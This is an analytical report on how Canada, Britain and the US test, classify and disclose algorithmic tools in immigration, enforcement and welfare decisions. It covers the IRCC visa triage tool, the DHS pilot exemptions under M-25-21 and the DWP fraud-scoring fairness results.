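Suppose applicants from the north and south of a country are equally likely to go home on time, but officers approve 99% of northerners and 80% of southerners because of an old prejudice. If the tool approves any group that officers have approved at least 90% of the time, northerners go into Tier 1 and southerners go to officers, who still refuse one in five. The daily check covers only Tier 1 files, so it includes no southerners, and officers agree with the tool on 99% of the files they check. Retraining the model on recent decisions reproduces the same pattern.

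IRCC's strongest defence is that the tool only approves applications. The southerners in the example face the same officer, with the same prejudice, as they would have without it. This limits the harm a good deal, but northerners now get faster answers than southerners for no good reason, and an officer who knows that the tool has already approved the easy files might read the rest more sceptically. The department trains officers not to treat a file as suspect because the tool did not approve it. It could test whether this training works by mixing some Tier 1 files into an ordinary officer's pile and comparing how often they are refused with how often similar files were refused before the tool was introduced. The daily check already provides the data on the mixed-in files.

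Even as a measure of agreement, 99% is hard to interpret alone. If officers approve 97% of simple files, a tool that approved simple files at random would agree with them 97% of the time. It would also help to know how often two officers agree on the same file, since no tool can be expected to match officers better than they match one another. If Tier 1 took 40% of the first million applications, the same share as in the Chinese pilot, the tool approved about 400,000, and a 1% disagreement rate means an officer would have disagreed with about 4,000 of those approvals.

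The check still has strengths. It is large, the tool's answer cannot sway officers because they do not know it, and a sudden change in the tool's behaviour would show up quickly. IRCC also tracks visitors who break their conditions after arrival, which is the nearest thing it has to independent evidence. A real evaluation would compare how often Tier 1 visitors break their conditions with how often visitors approved by officers in the ordinary way do. The department's public notices and briefings about the tool quote a time saving rather than this comparison.

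### What IRCC measured before each expansion

Before launch, IRCC asked the National Research Council, a federal research body, to review the method. The council found it "excellent". Nalbandian objects that the government was assessing itself. The review also covered only how IRCC built the model, which had not yet handled a live case.

The pilot's main result was faster processing. Low-risk files took 6 minutes 48 seconds before the tool, and Tier 1 files took 52 seconds with it, or 87% less. If 40% of applications went to Tier 1, as they did for China, that would save about 40,000 hours of officers' time per million applications. The saving is believable because officers no longer assess eligibility on those files, but this also makes it almost guaranteed, and it would be nearly as large if the tool approved the wrong people.

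IRCC expanded before it had this result. It began the Indian pilot in August 2018, and its assessment of the benefits, finished in late autumn, covered only China. It then planned to move to routine operation in autumn 2019. By 2020 it was running a third system, for Indian applications submitted through a visa centre. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, on the immigration lawyer's blog Meurrens on Immigration, gives an earlier start, with a Chinese pilot in 2017 and full use for China in 2018. If that is right, the system that officials described as a pilot in 2019 was already in full use for China.

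IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* for the Chinese applications is dated January 2020, 21 months after the pilot began. It lists nine privacy risks, including some related to notifying applicants and managing the sorting criteria. The department said it had resolved the risks or had a plan in progress.

On 24 January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced the largest expansion, under which the analytics would help sort every visitor visa application from outside Canada. The department updated the Chinese and Indian models and added one new model for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. In the announcement, it cited more than a million applications since 2018 and files assessed 87% faster. The 87% figure came from the Chinese pilot, so it is not evidence that a new model would work on applications from Nigeria or Brazil.

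The original reasons for choosing China and India make this gap more serious. Those two countries supplied about half of all applications (51.74% in 2018) and a lot of structured data. The new model had to cover every other country, including those with few applicants, and an overall agreement rate would hide a problem with any of them. If the daily checks include 30 files from a small country and officers agree on all 30, the true disagreement rate there could still be about 10%. Separate agreement rates by country, sex and age would resolve much of this uncertainty, and IRCC already holds the data to calculate them.

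### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the directive in 2019. It took effect on 1 April that year, and departments had to comply by 1 April 2020, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an unofficial copy of the text.

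The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that a department fills in about its own system, and the points for its answers determine an impact level from I to IV. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that prioritises employment insurance files, for example, the officials who wanted to use the model rated it "very effective", which added no points. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level.

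| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
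| Human must make the final decision | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments also have to set up tests for bias before launch, monitor outcomes and publish information on effectiveness. The visa tool is at level II, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question. That rating is defensible, since the tool cannot refuse anyone and a refused applicant can apply again. But at level II, no senior official has to approve the tool before it starts. This assessment is not a gate as defined in the first section, because nobody outside the programme has to approve the tool.

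Canada's rules on pilots are stricter than US federal rules, which exempt some pilots. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a pilot as production if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. The Chinese pilot would clearly have counted, but the Directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, and to older ones once they change significantly. Nalbandian writes that the Directive served as a best-practice guide for the visa tool. IRCC had said it was prepared to show full compliance once the Directive was in force. It had also helped the Treasury Board design the questionnaire, drawing on the visa pilot, but it published no assessment of that pilot's tool for almost four years.

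The guide gives a change in "the population of clients affected" as an example of a significant change. Adding every other country is a clear case, which probably explains why the assessment appeared when it did.

| Applications | Start of use | Assessment published |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas, China | April 2018 | 21 January 2022, 45 months later |
| Visitor visas, India (online) | August 2018 | 21 January 2022, 41 months later |
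| Spouses already in Canada | Spring 2021 | 5 August 2021, at least six weeks later |
| Visitor visas, all other countries | January 2022 | 21 January 2022, three days before the announcement |
| Extensions of visitors' stays | October 2022 | 7 October 2022 |

The visa date comes from IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), and the date for extensions from the Open Government Portal. The spouse tool is the worrying case because it started after April 2020, so the department should have published the assessment first. For the visa tool, the Directive did lead to an assessment before the biggest expansion, but three days is too short for outsiders to read it and object. The only expert review attached to the record is the National Research Council's from 2018, and IRCC acknowledges there that it does not cover everything the Directive requires. That review also predates the first launch,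 so it could not have examined the model IRCC added in 2022.

### The 2025 revision and the AI register

In autumn 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy to the clause on testing before launch, which covered bias and other unfair influences. It also proposed that a senior official in each department send the Treasury Board a signed-off summary of compliance before launch, and that departments log each time staff overruled a system. These changes would help with the visa tool's weak points, but nobody would be responsible for rejecting a department's summary.

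The revision followed in June 2025 and ended the exclusion of bodies such as the Auditor General's office. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had still mentioned that exclusion. The guide's description of production also changed, from systems working on real client information to systems that affect real clients. It is now clearer that a department can run a tool silently beside its officers on live files and compare the results before the Directive applies, which is a good way to evaluate the tool. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to meet the new requirements, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* in The Button Newsletter, a consultancy newsletter.

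The April 2020 cutoff still applies, with odd results. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a completed assessment for the visa tool. It lists none for the electronic travel authorization, a clearance for air travellers who do not need a visa, because IRCC built that system before assessments existed. Yet the travel authorization system can approve a traveller with no officer involved, which the visa tool cannot do.

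Canada added a public AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries covered technical capabilities in detail but included little about staff discretion, training or how officials handle uncertain results. Readers can learn from such a register that a tool exists, which is an improvement on Britain's handling of its asylum tools, but they would need error rates and the date of the last evaluation to judge whether the tool works.

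### The British streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Red applications got closer scrutiny from more senior staff and took longer. The department kept an undisclosed list of nationalities it considered higher risk, and applicants of those nationalities scored worse regardless of their own records.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool as unlawful race discrimination. They also argued that it reinforced its own results, because refusals counted against a nationality, which helped keep it on the list and led to more red ratings and refusals. Officers who saw a red rating were also more likely to look for reasons to refuse. The Home Office maintained that officers, not the tool, made the decisions. In August 2020, before the court ruled,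 it agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, leaving out nationality in the meantime.

Canada's tool has a milder version of the same loop, because each new model is trained on officers' earlier decisions. It also treats applicants differently by nationality. Until 2022 it could automatically approve only applicants from China and India, and since then it has used different models for those two countries than for everyone else. The main difference is that the British tool could mark an applicant down, while the Canadian one can only speed up an application or leave it at the usual pace.

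That difference also affects who complains. A person with a red rating can challenge it in court once somebody discovers that the rating exists. A Canadian who waits longer than a neighbour may never suspect that a tool was involved, and people with automatic approvals have no reason to object. In 2018 Petra Molnar and Lex Gill of the University of Toronto warned that automated immigration decisions could violate human rights. They had filed 27 requests for government records, many of which were still unanswered when Nalbandian wrote. But IRCC published its first assessment of the visa tool alongside a plan to expand its use. The Directive would probably not have applied if IRCC had used the tool only for China and India.

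The British challenge forced the Home Office to withdraw its tool but did not produce an evaluation. The case ended before a judge examined whether red ratings had predicted anything about applicants. The Home Office's current visa-sorting tool is on the public register, but the department has been less open about others. Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026) describes one that gives couples a red or green light depending on whether their marriage might be a sham.

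## US Homeland Security and the exemption for pilots

Canada counts a pilot as operational use if its results contribute to decisions about real people. US federal agencies, by contrast, must test and assess any AI tool that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, but can pilot it on real people before finishing those checks. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted a revised list of its AI tools. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people, had changed the status of a licence plate tool on that list from operational to pilot, about ten months after the tool went live. ICE gave no reason, and it deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards.

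### What the memorandum requires

The rules come from M-25-21, a memorandum that OMB issued on 3 April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 (2024), which set similar safeguards and also explicitly required agencies to check whether a tool performed worse for some demographic groups.

Under M-25-21, an AI tool is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action that has legal or binding force or otherwise significantly affects people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In law enforcement, these include identifying people by face or fingerprint, tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces and producing risk assessments of individuals. A tool can be high-impact even if a person reviews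 its output. An official may decide that a tool with a listed use does not meet the definition, but must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and its justification.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact tools:

1. Test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world.
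2. Complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the tool for poor performance and harm.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Keep it under human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

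An agency could do all this and still not know whether the tool improves on existing processes. The impact assessment must compare the two, but a qualitative analysis is enough. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate, and the independent reviewer can raise concerns but cannot block the tool.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices, and they must "safely discontinue" any high-impact tool that does not comply. Only the chief AI officer can waive a practice, and only after finding in writing that following it for that specific tool would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must reconfirm the waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary.

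### The pilot exemption, condition by condition

The memorandum exempts pilots "for a proposed AI use case" from the minimum practices, on four conditions.

The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The memorandum sets no maximum number of users, cases or months, so an agency could describe either a three-month trial in one office or a two-year trial in twenty offices as limited.

The chief AI officer must certify that the pilot may go ahead, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. This is a real check, because a named official can refuse. But that official is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and does not have to publish the certification or ask what the pilot will measure.

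When possible, people who may interact with the tool must be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. This requirement works for a chatbot on a benefits website, but it gives little protection to a person an officer stops in the street, and perhaps none to a driver whose number plate is read by a camera without their knowledge.

Agencies must still apply the minimum practices to pilots where practicable. They can train users and watch for errors in almost any pilot, so they should have something to report on most of the seven practices.

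There is good reason to exempt pilots, because an agency cannot find out how officers will use a tool in the field without letting some of them try it. Requiring every check first would prevent the trial that provides this evidence. But agencies do not have to collect the evidence during a pilot, and the memorandum does not set a date by which a pilot must pass the checks or end.

The reporting rules make the pilot label more attractive, because the label affects what an agency must disclose as well as what it must do. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI tools every year. An executive order created this requirement in 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. Under OMB's instructions for the 2025 inventories, which agencies began to publish in January 2026, agencies must fill in the nine fields about safeguards only for high-impact tools that are fully deployed.

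| Status of the tool | Must the agency follow the minimum practices? | Must it fill in the safeguard fields? | Must it publish a justification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact, deployed | Yes | Yes | Nothing to justify |
| High-impact, deployed, with a waiver | All except those waived | Yes | Yes |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | No | No | Yes |
| High-impact, in a pilot | Where practicable | No | No |

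An agency can keep using a high-impact tool without following the practices if it grants a waiver, reclassifies the tool, or calls the use a pilot. It must publish its reasons for a waiver or reclassification, but not for a pilot. The inventory also uses the same date field for the start of a pilot and the start of operation, so readers cannot see when a tool moved from one to the other.

### Mobile Fortify

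ICE officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity documents. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose software compares them with government records and returns possible matches with personal details. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists ICE's use as operational from 20 May 2025. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

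ICE listed the app as deployed and high-impact in the January 2026 inventory, eight months after launch. It marked pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, the independent review, monitoring, training, the fail-safe, appeals and user feedback as in progress. It had not described the app's potential impacts because it planned to identify them during the impact assessment. The only check ICE listed as done was the app's security approval, known as an authorization to operate.

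ICE explained the lack of testing by saying that CBP owns the matching models and that ICE had not trained, tested or evaluated them. Under the memorandum, an agency without access to a model must test it some other way, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers. ICE could have had officers photograph volunteers of known identity, at night and at awkward angles, and counted the wrong matches.

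CBP's experience is a poor substitute for such a test. Its systems mainly serve border crossings, airports and trusted-traveller programmes, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, and face recognition is less accurate on poor images. Larger searches also produce more false matches. If the software matched two different people once in every ten million comparisons, one search of 1.2 billion images would produce about 120 wrong candidates. The real rate may be much lower, and the app may search only some of the images, but DHS has not published a performance rate for the app.

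The rate matters because of how officers use the result. In November 2025 the privacy campaign group EPIC and 24 other organisations wrote to DHS's chief privacy officer to ask that ICE stop using face recognition in the field (EPIC, 2025). They objected that people cannot refuse a scan, and that officers apparently may treat a match as definitive proof of immigration status despite evidence to the contrary. CBP itself checks identity documents when there is an issue with a match. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a case, documented by the news site 404 Media, in which the app misidentified the same woman twice during a raid. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it does show that officers should not treat a match as definitive proof.

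The privacy check was also limited. A preliminary privacy review dated 12 May 2025, eight days before launch, found that the app needed a privacy impact assessment. Privacy officers at ICE and CBP then decided that existing documents were sufficient. EPIC objects that the main ICE assessment they relied on covers people under investigation or subject to removal, whereas officers can scan anyone they meet, including US citizens, and keep the photographs for 15 years.

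The revised inventory still listed Mobile Fortify as deployed and high-impact. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) dates the revision to 12 June and quotes the new entry on monitoring: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." ICE gave no results from that monitoring. By then, DHS had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact tools, according to *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), an article on the government technology news site FedScoop. DHS had not posted any update when the April deadline passed. If ICE finished the required work only after 3 April, it should have stopped using the app from that date until the work was done.

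DHS did not call Mobile Fortify a pilot, although House Homeland Security Committee Democrats say ICE sent it into the field while it was still in beta testing. The exemption would have been hard to justify for an app used across the country, but if DHS had claimed it, the January inventory would not have needed the "in progress" entries that alerted critics.

### The licence plate tool

ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis tool became operational in September 2025. DHS said the tool helps investigators find vehicle movements and patterns they might otherwise miss. Tracking private vehicles over time is on the memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses, and ICE accepted that label for the tool. In January 2026, MeriTalk, another news site on government technology, reported that the tool's independent review and impact assessment were unfinished, that ICE was still setting up user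 training, and that the tool had no fail-safe.

In the July revision, the tool was listed as a pilot again and the safeguard fields were empty. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the fields had all previously read "in-progress". The deletion therefore removed the public record that the work was unfinished, but no test results.

Once labelled a pilot, the tool could keep running without meeting the seven practices, which deployed high-impact tools had to meet by 3 April or stop. The new label also explains the empty fields, since OMB requires those entries only for deployed tools, though ICE could have left them in place.

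Returning a tool to pilot status can be the right decision. If ICE realised in the spring that it could not show the tool was safe, withdrew it from most investigators and kept a small trial going to collect evidence, the evaluation requirement worked as intended. If the same investigators went on using the tool in the same way, ICE changed only its official status. Readers could tell which happened from the number of people who used the tool before and after the change, the pilot's end date and the date the chief AI officer certified the pilot, but ICE does not have to publish any of these.

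The wording of the exemption counts against ICE because it covers a "proposed" use, and ICE had been using this tool operationally for months. An agency could argue that it was proposing a new and narrower use, but it would have to describe that use. If ICE had not stopped using the tool, begun the pilot, obtained a waiver or finished the required practices by 3 April, it was breaking the rule until it did one of these.

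Press reports describe licence plate scanning on a scale that would be hard to call limited, although they may concern a different tool. 404 Media's *This App Lets ICE Track Vehicles and Owners Across the Country* reported on an app that instantly scans a plate, adds it to a database of billions of records and shows where else the vehicle has been. In November 2026, Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* covered an investigation that found officers were scanning plates at random, as ICE moved to extend its contract for nationwide plate data.

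### The Hurricane Score and the tools that changed category

The same revision retired a much older tool, the Hurricane Score. ICE began using it in February 2019 on people in its Alternatives to Detention programme, who live in the community while their immigration cases are pending. The programme had nearly 200,000 people in late 2024. The tool scored each person's risk of absconding from one to five, with five the highest. According to Fortune (2024), its inputs included number of violations, time in the programme and whether the person had a travel document. Officers could consider the score when deciding how closely to supervise someone. DHS said in 2024 that the score informed human decisions and did not itself decide on detention, deportation or surveillance.

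A score like this is hard to evaluate once officers use it. If they supervise high scorers more closely, fewer high scorers will disappear, and an accurate score will look wrong. An evaluator would need outcomes for people whose officers never saw their score, which ICE could have collected in a trial before launch. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, guessed that ICE dropped the score because it had not helped as intended. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment on the revision. The retirement may show that the deadline worked, but ICE had already used the score for more than seven years.

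ICE also retired a high-impact tool that scored job applicants' résumés, which it had started using only in January 2026, before testing was complete. Other changes in the revision were corrections or new classifications:

- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. In January it had listed the same tool as not yet deployed.
- CBP decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact after all. It gave no justification in the inventory and erased safeguard entries that it had already filled in.
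- DHS downgraded a search tool for visa applicants' data, and explained that the output was not a principal basis for any decision.
- The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, raised a tool called Answer Engine to high-impact. The tool went live on 11 June, and the agency marked the appeal process as not applicable.

The translation tool matters most for judging the licence plate case because it shows that a DHS status label could be wrong for months without anyone outside the department being able to tell. Bowman credited DHS with a good disclosure once it had corrected the entry.

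Reclassifying a tool was a more common way around the practices than calling it a pilot. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS listed 51 active tools as high-impact in January and another 46 as presumed high-impact but judged not to be. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool outputs only address data and that officers check each lead. But Hendrix cites a user guide, obtained by 404 Media, which shows that ELITE maps potential deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. An officer who goes to a wrong address from ELITE has acted on the tool's output, even if somebody reviewed it first.

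### How other agencies met the deadline

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and classified roughly 430 of them (12%) as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They judged another 110 not to be high-impact, although these were on the list of uses presumed to be, and 46 of those were at DHS. After the AI risk management deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and published their answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

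| Agency | High-impact tools | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in all nine safeguard fields; moved four tools back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Homeland Security | More than 50, at various stages | Posted no update until July |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Met some requirements; listed no appeal process for either tool |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance; said it had paused or ended any tool that fell short |
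| NASA | 1 | Said it had the proper guardrails, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as not done |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met all requirements; reclassified a records tool as not high-impact |
| Energy | 2 deployed, until it reclassified them | Decided that the two, both Copilot assistants, were not high-impact |

The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had also not posted an update by then. Some small agencies reported no high-impact tools.

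Veterans Affairs is the most useful comparison because it is a large department that filled in the forms on time despite having more high-impact tools than DHS, including some that help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. Its entries are self-reported, though, and a "yes" under testing does not include what the test found. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, noted that Veterans Affairs had published more detail about its safeguards a year earlier.

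Some reclassifications look reasonable, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But agencies almost never used the waiver, which requires a written risk assessment and annual renewal. The reporters found one, from the Department of Energy, which waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That tool did not need a waiver because it was not classified as high-impact. Agencies may have used so few waivers partly because relabelling a tool takes less effort than justifying an exception.

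### DHS's explanations, its critics and the new directive

DHS has explained its classifications mainly by arguing that the tools support officers who make the decisions. The Home Office defends its asylum summaries in the same way. Wirtschafter considers the "principal basis" test extremely narrow. Friedler argues that when a person and a tool both contribute to a decision, it is hard to tell whether the tool is a principal basis for it, and much easier to tell whether the tool is part of the process at all. A test based on whether the tool is part of the process would cover ELITE, but also many trivial tools, so it would need a separate threshold for how serious the decision is.

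A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days when the reporters enquired in April. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse, since agencies had known the deadline for a year. Many of the practices also date from the 2024 memorandum, so agencies had two years to prepare for those.

The GAO found in February that the January version of the inventory contained the required information, but *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The GAO checked whether the information was there, and "in progress" is a permitted answer. Hendrix found that more than 80% of the safeguard fields were empty, but that number overstates the problem. Only 55 of the 238 tools counted were high-impact,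 so most of those fields could properly be blank. More seriously, the department's inspector general had earlier found that DHS omitted 66 of the AI uses on its internal list from the public one without formal justification.

M-25-21 was still the governing memorandum in October 2026, but DHS had changed its own rules. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that a revised directive, which took effect in September, allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman objected that the officer can do this without a review by the department's privacy and civil rights staff, notice to Congress or the public, or an end date. An ICE spokesperson said that the agency's use of AI remains subject to governance and reporting requirements.

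Waivers under the directive must be consistent with government-wide policy, so they cannot exempt ICE from the budget office's seven practices. For a pilot, though, the same chief AI officer can exempt ICE from those practices with an unpublished certificate.

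## Fraud scoring at the British welfare department

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most of the country's benefits, has published results for a tool that picks housing benefit claims for review. In a 2019 pilot, 64% of reviews of high-risk claims led to a change in the claimant's benefit. After three years of routine use, about one in three did. DWP also uses a machine-learning model to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. DWP found that the model picks out older people and foreign nationals more often than others, but lacked the data to test for differences by race, sex or disability.

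### The housing benefit pilot

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Local councils run it with funding from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), and claimants must tell the council about changes such as a new job or a partner moving in. DWP's risk model estimates the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed. In a full case review, the council asks for all the claimant's details and evidence again and recalculates the award.

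Sixteen councils reviewed high-risk and medium-risk claims in the pilot. DWP reported in *A5/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, that 64% of the high-risk reviews and 22% of the medium-risk ones changed the claimant's entitlement. It concluded that the model was a good predictor and ordered councils to review the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country each year from April 2020. At £21.43 a review, that would cost about £8.6 million a year. After a delay during the pandemic, DWP restarted the scheme in October 2020, with up to 200,000 reviews over six months. Councils could opt out until the following financial year. DWP justified the restart with the same pilot figures in its circular *A9/2020* (2020).

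The campaign group Big Brother Watch later obtained DWP's data on the results. Its *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that after three years only one in three people reviewed had been receiving the wrong amount, and that councils had spent about £4.4 million checking people whose benefit was correct. At £21.43 each, that covers about 205,000 reviews. If those were two thirds of the total, councils reviewed about 308,000 claims and found something to change in about 103,000. At the pilot's hit rate, about 111,000 reviews would have found nothing wrong, over 90,000 fewer than the estimated 205,000.

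A "hit" in these figures is any change in entitlement, which may come from an honest mistake rather than fraud. The one-in-three rate is also closer to the pilot's result for medium-risk claims than to its result for high-risk ones.

### Why the hit rate fell

DWP's circulars suggest several possible causes. The department based the number of claims to review on the funding it had secured, not on a minimum score, so the 400,000 may have included claims that the pilot would have rated medium-risk. The pilot may also have tested a different version of the model. DWP withdrew its earlier risk data in January 2020 while it developed and tested a new method, and councils began receiving the new scores that spring.

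The reviews also became lighter. Under the first circular, claimants had to supply all their details again. After the restart, councils could start from the evidence they already held and ask the claimant for more where possible. Councils find fewer changes in a lighter review, so they may have missed errors in some of the 205,000 claims.

DWP could have separated these causes by having councils review a few thousand randomly chosen claims each year. If the hit rate fell for those claims too, the cause would probably be the reviews or the claimants, and if it fell only for high-scoring claims, the cause would probably be the model. The published pilot results include no random or low-risk group, so they cannot show how much better the model was than chance.

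The pilot figures also leave out how reviews affect claimants. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, a page for claimants in southern England, warns that the council will suspend a claim if the claimant does not complete the review within a month. The council says that being selected does not mean it suspects the claimant of anything. The scheme is still running, and for 2026/27 DWP has asked the council to review only claims from people of pension age.

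### The Universal Credit advances model

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance, a loan against their first payment, to cover bills while they wait. DWP used to see every applicant in person before paying one. Once people could apply online, fraud grew quickly. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, counted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

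The model was part of DWP's response. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry for the tool on the public algorithm register, it learns from the characteristics and outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. Like the Canadian visa tool, it learns partly from officials' past judgements, so a fraud nobody suspected presumably counts as honest in the data.

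When a request for an advance scores high, an official reviews the available information before payment and approves or declines it. A declined claimant can ask again, and the main Universal Credit claim continues separately. The official does not see the score or know that the model sent the request. DWP also sends officials a random sample of low-scoring requests so it can estimate how much fraud the model misses. These safeguards are better than those the Home Office has for its asylum summaries.

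The move from trial to routine use is hard to date. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* puts the start in 2021-22, while the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* dates it from May 2022. The public learned of the model from an NAO report on 7 July 2022, according to *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* by Public Law Project, a legal charity. Until then, DWP had refused to give the charity details under freedom of information law. The NAO reported a plan to use the model to stop payments before they went out, which suggests DWP first tried it on advances it had already paid. The register entry does not give a launch date or record who approved routine use.

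There is little evidence on fairness testing at launch. DWP maintains that it followed its governance requirements, including its equality duty, throughout design and testing. UKAuthority later reported that the department was analysing fairness every week, but the earliest public analysis seems to date from February 2024, 21 months after May 2022.

### What the fairness analyses found

Public Law Project obtained the February 2024 analysis under freedom of information. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP saw "no immediate concerns" of unfair treatment. A statistically significant gap is unlikely to be due to chance but can still be small, so its size matters too. In July 2025, DWP published the sizes of the gaps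 for requests made in 2024-25 in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

The table compares each group with a reference group. A 2 in the first column of figures means the model referred the group twice as often. A 0.5 in the second means officials declined half as large a share of the group's referrals.

| Group | Reference group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
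|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

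The figure of 49 is the most striking but the least reliable, because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying, because the model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

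DWP counts a result as good if a group's referral rate and the share of its referrals that are correct are both higher or both lower than the comparison group's. This test is too lenient. Couples pass it because both figures are lower than for single people. But the model refers couples only slightly less often, while their referrals are only about a quarter as likely to be correct. If the model judged both groups by the same standard of risk, it would probably refer far fewer couples. People who reported an illness also pass, although their referrals are correct only about half as often as other people's.

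Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that DWP could test. Questions about the others are optional, and DWP analyses the answers only when at least 70% of a group responds. The response rate among claimants the model rated high-risk was below that. DWP tested illness and couple status instead, but warned that neither can stand in for disability or marriage. It also could not test combinations of characteristics, such as older women from ethnic minorities. The 70% rule sensibly guards against misleading statistics, but DWP could have surveyed a sample of referred claimants to get the missing data. Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

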